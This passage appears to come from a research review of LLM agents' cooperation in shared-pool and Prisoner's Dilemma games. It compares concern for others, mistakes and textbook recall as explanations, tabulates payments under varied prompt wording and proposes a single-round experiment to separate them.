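Of the three explanations, concern for others fits the shared-pool results least well. At p = 0, a payment lowers the payer's own payoff and helps nobody, yet most models paid. In *CoopEval*, the models also justified their cooperation mainly by their own payoffs and almost never mentioned unequal payoffs. These written reasons may not have caused the models' choices, but they are consistent with the models' defection in single rounds.

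Mistakes explain more of the agents' behavior. The shared-pool prompt did not show the running total, so an agent that added up the payments wrongly might keep paying after the group had reached the target. Qwen and Grok also mostly gave the wrong answer when the researchers asked whether, at high risk, paying an equal share was worth more than never paying. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly at both high and low risk, but they still paid almost the same amount at both.

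The wording of the goal mattered a great deal. The original prompt said that the group "must" reach its target and never said what the individual player should want. Huynh and colleagues replaced such phrases with neutral ones, and then added a sentence saying that only the agent's own final cash payoff mattered. At p = 0, the average payments per player were:

| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording and stated goal |
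|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Claude and Gemini could evidently work out that paying was pointless, since they did so once the prompt told them what to maximise. Without that instruction, they may have treated reaching the target as their task, which is a preference about the outcome rather than concern for the other players. With the stated goal, both still paid about 20 units at p = 0.1.

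The evidence for recall is indirect. Models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma in *CoopEval*, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because the game is simple or appears often in training data. The strongest scaling effects came with fractional penalties, which are rarer in textbooks than small whole numbers, but models may also just handle fractions worse. There is also some evidence against recall, since play in most games in the scaling experiment did not cleanly match any of the four textbook strategies that Han and colleagues checked, including tit-for-tat.

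A single-round experiment could separate the three explanations. Suppose cooperating costs an agent 1 point and gives an anonymous partner b points. With no later rounds, the agent cannot be cooperating for the sake of future benefits. The prompt should not tell it to maximise its own points, since recent models would then almost always defect. The researchers could then change one feature at a time:

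| Change | If the agent values the partner's payoff | If it makes mistakes | If it recalls a textbook game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set b to 0 | Cooperation stops | Cooperation may continue | Cooperation may continue |
| State both players' payoffs for every choice | No change | Play moves towards the agent's best choice | Little change |
| Replace a familiar story with an unfamiliar one | No change | Little change | Play changes |
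| Multiply all payoffs by 10 | No change | Play may change | Play may change if the numbers look unfamiliar |

Varying b also yields predictions that can be tested on new choices. An agent that gives weight α to its partner's payoff cooperates if αb is greater than 1. If it cooperates at b = 3 but not at b = 1, its α lies between 1/3 and 1. It should therefore pay 2 points to give its partner 7, but refuse to pay 2 points to give it 1.5. If it makes either choice differently, a fixed weight on its partner's payoff cannot explain all its choices, even if it fitted the original ones.
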